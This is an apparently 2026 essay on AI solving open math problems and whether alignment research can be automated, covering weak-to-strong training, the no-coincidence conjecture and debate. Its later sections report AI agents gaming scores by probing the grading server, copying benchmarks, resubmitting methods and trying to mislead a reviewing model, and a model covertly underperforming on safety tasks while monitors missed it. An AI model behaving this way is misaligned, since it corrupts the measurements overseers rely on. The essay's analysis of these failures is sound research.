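The model constructed a large set of complex numbers of magnitude 1 in a number field, which is a system of numbers that extends the fractions. Each represents a step of length 1 in the plane. In a suitable set of n points, most such steps lead from one point in the set to another, so the number of pairs of points at distance 1 is roughly n times the number of steps.

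In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Gowers and Noga Alon, checked, simplified and generalized the model's argument. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Many people had tried the problem, and Logic Matters suggests they may have missed the counterexample because they believed the conjecture.

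A later experiment used more feedback, though not a numerical score. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, and it reached the central structure of OpenAI's proof. Its developers already knew that OpenAI had disproved the conjecture when they chose the problem, so this is weaker evidence about what such a system can discover.

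The proof also created new work for search by giving the question a useful graded score, which it had lacked. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites an explicit lower bound by Will Sawin and a paper by Emmerich on optimizing the certificates for such bounds.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps defined by polynomials. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original one. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions on July 19, 2026, and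 Claude Fable 5 had found it.

A computer can easily check such a counterexample by expanding the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then verifying that the map sends two given points to the same place, which proves that it has no inverse. This check is as quick and exact as the one for a cap set, but there is no obvious graded score to guide a search, because a map whose determinant is almost constant need not be close to a counterexample.

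The ten results that OpenAI published on August 1 go further beyond program search. At least five are statements about every object of some kind: every sphere packing, every binary code, every arithmetic circuit for a certain calculation, every strategy in a type of quantum game, and every convex body with a certain property. No single construction can prove such a statement. Other results are closer to constructions, such as the first example of a non-sofic group, which is a group that finite arrangements cannot approximate in a certain sense.

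SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that the Lean proofs leave no step unproven. Lean confirmed the results afterward but did not guide the search. OpenAI says finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, excluding the problems the model failed to solve.

A few days later, Gowers observed that for nearly all of the most famous problems solved by AI, the solution was an example or counterexample. Gowers suggested that this is because models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and try many approaches that a person would dismiss as unlikely to work, and doubted that they have a special talent for finding examples. Trying many approaches suits some ways of finding an example, such as testing standard objects or choosing one at random. It is less suited to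 improving a failed guess step by step, which requires judging whether the approach is making progress. In evolutionary search, a graded score computed outside the model measures that progress.

The results since August support Gowers's doubt. In djbinder's count, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues find a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372 results, and classify most of the rest as general proofs. Almost all of those results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a general statement about all the nontrivial zeros of one function.

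Subject matter also seems to have been only a temporary limit. Quanta Magazine attributed the success on Erdős problems mainly to most of them being in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which had proved more accessible to language models. Two months later, OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

### Which conditions remain

The need for a graded score came from evolutionary search, which improves candidates by selecting among failures and cannot do so if every failure scores zero. A proof-writing model can work through an argument, detect where it breaks down and change direction without an external score. Gowers may have been right that in August models were poor at judging their progress, but they were already good enough to solve major problems.

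The model doesn't need an isolated part to work on either, and its answer doesn't need a short description. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026).

Checking remains necessary, but each candidate can take far more work to check. FunSearch needed about a million checks to find one good object, while a proof-writing model may need only one check of its final argument. Nine experts could examine the unit distance proof by hand, but this stops being practical when a model produces proofs in bulk. In OpenAI's October release, 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 that depended at least partly on human readers. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One of the most important results, on whether an algorithm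 can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relied on two other papers from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed, so an error in either could undermine it.

The check also has to be reliable, and Lean is much harder to fool than a typical scoring program. But Lean only confirms that an argument proves a particular formal statement. If that statement is easier than the original problem, the proof can be correct without solving the original, much as a program can exploit a loophole in its score. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

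Comparing the statements is much easier than reading the proofs, at least when the concepts are standard. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can check those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

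An exact statement that people accept is therefore the condition that has weakened least. If anything, it has become more important, because it is now often all that a user has to supply. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, writes that a link to the problem statement should be enough to set a model to work. The evidence for this condition partly reflects selection, since people gave the models problems that already had such statements. But the condition also matters because, without an agreed statement, a model can propose one and prove it, but people still have to decide whether it captures what they wanted to know, which neither a scoring program nor Lean can do for them.

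| Condition | Program search | Proof-writing models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap automatic check | needed for every candidate | not needed to find a proof, but needed to check proofs in bulk |
| Graded score | needed | not needed |
| Small part to evolve | needed by FunSearch, less so by AlphaEvolve | not needed |
| Check that is hard to cheat | needed | needed |
| Solution with a short description | needed for very large objects | not needed |
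| Exact statement accepted in advance | needed | needed |

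## Whether alignment theory has the same features

A model can prove a statement only after somebody has written it down, and in alignment theory, writing the statement is often the unsolved part. Some alignment problems have a number that a computer can calculate. A few are precisely stated conjectures, so Lean could check a proof. For others, such as what makes an AI system an agent or its reports honest, researchers are still looking for the right definition.

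### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Weak-to-strong training is a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from the labels, and researchers measure how much the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

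The score is called the performance gap recovered. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of a test right, and the student would get 80 percent if it trained on correct labels. If the student gets 75 percent after training only on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, using a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Each copy worked as an agent in its own closed computing environment, where it could propose ideas, train models and share findings with the others. The agents did not have the correct labels but could send predictions to a separate server that returned a score.

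Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97, closing almost the entire gap, in five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The efforts were not equal, since the two researchers would have put in only 112 hours at eight hours a day, and they were adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones.

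One of their methods, which scored 0.78, works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several phrasings and both orders of the answers.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example.
3. Combine the two opinions into a corrected label. If the teacher chooses answer A and is right 60 percent of the time on such examples, while the student's own leaning gives B an 80 percent chance, then B is correct with a probability of about 73 percent.
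4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use the trained student to improve the corrections, and go through this step twice.

The agents made faster progress when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and a fixed workflow hurt their performance. Wen and colleagues also argue against choosing ideas by evolutionary search, because selecting by score alone may discard an idea when its training run fails over one bad setting, which an agent could find in the logs and fix. This advice comes from their development runs, not from a controlled test.

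### Transfer and cheating

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the scores of two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

The researchers then tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method depends on the untrained student's own leanings, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. (The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78.)

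The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so an agent ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On the coding task, an agent grouped the programs by which model had written them, because some models wrote more correct programs than others.
- Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the labels directly.
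- Some trained many versions from different random starts, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some changed one prediction at a time. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted these exploits, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught, so the exploits do not invalidate the main result. But methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also passed a standard check for such shortcuts, doing well on harder test questions from other sources. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

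Anthropic describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The researchers could calculate that measure only because they already had the correct labels. People supervising an AI system more capable than themselves would not have those labels, so they could not calculate the measure in the situation that motivates the research.

### Ten failures with public tests

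In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten failures closer to those of deployed systems. These included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model.

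The researchers put much of their effort into making the score hard to cheat. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that gained nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark stayed hidden from them. Another model read each method's code before the code ran. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the small model's general abilities.

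On all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

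The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, sometimes in more than one way. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. The true number may be higher, since this count includes only what another AI model detected.

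In a small trial on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Because the agent had optimized for this audit, the result is weak evidence about failures that the audit misses. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general limitation, since the agents have no score to improve when a new or rare failure has no benchmark.

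### A conjecture about coincidences

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, has posed a precise conjecture. It is based on Tim Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never turn two different strings of bits into the same string, so they can be run backward. For a circuit on 3n bits, the question is whether it turns any string that ends in n zeros into another string that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million strings (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them at random, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros again, so we expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability that there are none is less than 1 in 10^440.

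A circuit can have this unlikely property for a simple reason. If it always flips the last bit, for example, every string that ends in 0 becomes one that ends in 1. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that every circuit with the property has a reason that is short and quick to check. More exactly, there should be an efficient algorithm that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice, such that:

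- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the algorithm accept;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice does not have to be a proof. The property covers all 2^(2n) strings that end in n zeros, and a full proof might be impossibly long. The algorithm may also accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones.

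The connection with AI is that trained networks perform well, which random networks almost never do. If such behavior always has a short explanation, people might be able to find it and use it to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. The center also works on estimating a network's behavior without sampling, because a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing harmful behavior that occurs on one input in a billion.

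Sometimes a calculation can replace the tests. Suppose one unit of a network outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, we can calculate without running it that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For a whole network, the calculation would have to account for how the outputs of many such units depend on one another at every layer.

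The conjecture suits a proof-writing model better than program search, because there is no obvious graded score for a partial proof. It may also be very hard to settle. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could decide whether a circuit has the property without any advice, and the conjecture would be true. An unconditional refutation would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. A refutation that relies on a standard assumption might be easier.

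The exact wording is also provisional. The center's researchers first tried a simpler version about random networks of points that contain no triangles, but it turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason, so they moved to circuits. They would revise the conjecture again if someone found a similarly uninteresting reason for the circuit version to be true. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed that the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. But a proof of the conjecture would still leave open how closely the circuits resemble trained neural networks.

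### Debates with one false step

Debate is another alignment proposal that researchers have formalized mathematically. Two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge. In the recursive version, debater A divides the question into parts and answers each one, and debater B picks a part to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed part until it is small enough for the judge to decide.

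*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a weakness in this procedure. A can divide the question so that only one of the answers is wrong and neither debater can work out which. For example, suppose A says that 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The last claim is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, and B can easily find the mistake because the number is small. But for a number with hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing a divisor. B then knows that A is wrong but may be unable to say which claim is false.

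In the new protocol, B gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the mistake. If one of q claims is false and B cannot tell which, B can give each a probability of 1 − 1/q. A cannot exploit these estimates without knowing which claim is false, and A does not know either. The proof uses computational indistinguishability, the cryptographic concept of two things that no efficient procedure can tell apart.

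A theorem about debate applies only if its assumptions fit the questions people want to ask. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that the assumptions of existing protocols do. The protocols assume that a person can judge each small part correctly and that combining the answers is straightforward. But to decide whether an AI system is safe, people have to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

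For example, suppose ten tests each have a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about 0.1 percent of the time. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared assumption is false and makes every test fail, all ten miss it at least 10 percent of the time. The 50 percent estimate for each test could be correct, and the combined estimate would still be too low by a factor of 100.

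### When the definition is what people are looking for

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. This definition is too weak to serve as a formal requirement. A system could leave the off switch alone but hide its mistakes so that nobody wants to press the switch. We could add that it must not hide mistakes, but we would then have to define hiding, and decide whether the system may use true arguments to persuade people to leave it on. A computer can check whether a system meets a given definition, but not whether the definition captures what people want.

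An agent is just as hard to define. One possible definition is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A finished chess program with the rules built in would keep playing the same way if the rules of the actual game changed, so it is not an agent under this definition, even though it chooses moves to win. The process that trained the program might be one, because it would have produced a different program under other rules. Some people will accept this result, and others will reject the definition because of it. In practice, the difference between a tool and an agent can also be small. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that a simple loop that carries out a tool's suggestions is enough to turn the tool into an agent.

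The obvious score for honest reports cannot distinguish a model that reports the faults it has detected in a program from one that reports what human experts would conclude. Both models give the same answer, and get the same score, on every program where the experts are right. They differ only where the experts are wrong, and nobody has the correct labels for those programs, so more test questions of the same kind would not help.

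Researchers can still measure parts of the problem. One benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study tests whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Another measure compares how well a model can recognize flaws in an answer with how many it points out when asked. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, reports that this gap was surprisingly small but did not shrink as models grew. Both measures depend on establishing what a model knows, which is the original question when the model knows more than its examiners.

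### Is judging easier than producing?

If good alignment research is much easier to recognize than to produce, people could leave most of the production to AI. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote the 2022 essay and later co-wrote the paper on the weak-to-strong experiment, argues that it probably is. In many fields, judging is easier than producing. People can see who is winning a football match without playing well themselves, and they can compare phones without knowing how to build one.

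For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong.

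Leike names exceptions, such as code with a deliberately hidden flaw. He also concedes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. But he argues that if nobody could recognize a solution to alignment, human research would fail too, because whoever found the solution could not convince anyone else.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, to whether solutions are generally easy to check. If they were, people could delegate almost anything, and Wentworth does not think they can.

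The familiar examples of work that is easier to check than to do are also a biased sample, since people tend to delegate work they can check. In computer science, the claim that checking is easier than solving applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some other tasks are easier to do than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

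However, a client who receives a program that is too complicated to judge can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Another AI system can also look for flaws. The main reason to expect AI assistance to make judging easier is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been pointed out.

It works less well when the problem is an omission. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter describes asking a language model whether a theory lacks an important idea. The commenter can usually check an idea the model names, but if the model answers that the theory looks good, there is no way to verify that nothing is missing.

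The essay under discussion, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between kinds of research by how people can evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by a number | whether the number improves | weak-to-strong training |
| Ordinary science | experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs | testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims |
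| Conceptual | thinking and arguing | defining agency, or asking how to find out what a model knows |

Relativity required new concepts, but it belongs in the second row because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last. He therefore worries most about automating conceptual alignment research.

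He also answers Leike's further argument. People judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack such evidence about an AI system, so its work can be harder to judge even if the text is the same.

One objection is that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The same commenter found two figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, one about ten times the other. Repeating the experiments would confirm both. The commenter thinks one experiment measured something else, an explanation somebody had to think of before anyone could test it. Carlsmith replies in the discussion that the distinction depends on whether people can test an idea once they have it, not on how they came up with it. The example therefore stays in the second row, but an AI system that never has such ideas would still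 be a poor scientist.

Carlsmith expects experiments to make conceptual work easier to judge. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because even simple experiments involve many small judgments. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checks only the results would miss this.

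Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) reported little progress on tasks that are both hard to do and hard to grade, even though Anthropic's researchers had worked on them for much of 2025. He still thinks the problem is manageable, because the first goal is an AI researcher about as good as human ones, whose work people can read and understand. He and Carlsmith are closer than their general arguments suggest, since both rely on measurable work to get started and are less sure about the rest.

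### Why a cheated score matters more in alignment

When a search finds overlapping discs that score as a valid packing, people know exactly what overlap means, so they can correct the scoring program and run the search again. The mistake wastes some computing time. Whether the discs overlap also doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking them.

Alignment researchers usually have no such definition to compare the score with. They want to know how a model will behave in use, including in untested situations. According to Bowkis and colleagues, they cannot measure this directly, because they cannot safely put a model where it could do serious harm to see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or measurements of the model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal.

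Optimization makes this judgment harder. If agents improve their work until human reviewers approve it, the remaining mistakes are the ones that reviewers tend to miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but if a safety assessment is too favorable, the mistake may come to light only after a dangerous model is released. Agents may eventually design the tests as well, and a flaw in a test would affect all the research that relied on it.

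Chen and colleagues asked their agents to fix ten failures, including reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure instead of doing what people wanted. An agent that cheats on its score in this task is itself reward hacking, and it could report that it has solved the problem.

A low score can mislead people too. In OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as research on improving AI capabilities. The model did not disclose its weaker effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

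### Three problems and six conditions

The conditions that made mathematical problems suitable for search apply very differently to these problems.

| Condition | Weak-to-strong training | No-coincidence conjecture | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap automatic check | yes, after a training run of under two hours | yes, if the proof is in Lean | only where people know the answer |
| Graded score | yes | none obvious | only for parts of the problem |
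| Small part to evolve | the training method, with models and data fixed | not needed for a proof | depends on the definition |
| Check that is hard to cheat | no | yes | no |
| Solution with a short description | yes, often under a page of pseudocode | not needed for a proof | unknown |
| Exact statement accepted in advance | yes for the experiment, no for supervising more capable AI | exact but provisional | no |

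Weak-to-strong training looks most like the problems that AlphaEvolve solved, and agents made rapid progress on it. It lacks a reliable check, although Chen and colleagues' precautions show that people can make cheating much harder. The conjecture has an excellent check but no graded score, like many of the problems that proof-writing models have solved. The problem of getting honest reports has no exact statement, which even proof-writing models need.

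### Turning a vague question into an exact one

Computability is a precedent for finding a widely accepted definition. In the early 1930s, mathematicians had no exact account of what a mechanical procedure can compute. Within a few years, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed definitions that looked different and proved that they were equivalent. This convinced most mathematicians that the definitions captured the right idea. The definitions also allowed them to prove that some problems, such as deciding whether any given program stops, have no general solution.

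Proof-writing models could make this kind of work much faster in alignment. A researcher could ask a model for a system that satisfies a proposed definition of corrigibility but still manipulates people, or for a proof that the definition has some desirable consequence or is equivalent to a rival definition. Lean could check the answers. People would still have to choose the definition, but judging a few lines and their proven consequences is easier than judging a long philosophical argument. Researchers could find the flaw in a bad definition within a day, when it might otherwise go unnoticed for years because nobody had time to examine it.

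Parts of alignment theory have already developed in this way. The no-coincidence principle began as an informal remark, and the center's researchers rejected one formal version because it was true for an uninteresting reason. Debate began as a proposal that people could only argue about. Once researchers had described it exactly, they could identify the attack with one hidden false claim and design a protocol against it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check, so AI could help with more questions as they become exact.

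Program search may help less with alignment theory. Carlsmith counts formalizing agency as conceptual research, so the step that makes everything else checkable is hard to check. Different definitions of agency or corrigibility may also turn out not to be equivalent, unlike those of computation. People might want conflicting properties in an AI system, in which case a model could prove that no system has them all. The proof would be useful, but people would still have to decide which properties to give up.

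A theorem can also be correct but about the wrong object. *Formal Verification is Overrated* treats verification as an important part of AI safety but warns against overstating what it can do, partly because explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A formal definition of honest reporting would have to specify what it means for a network to know something. A proof would then have to apply to a real network with billions of parameters, not only to a simplified model of one.
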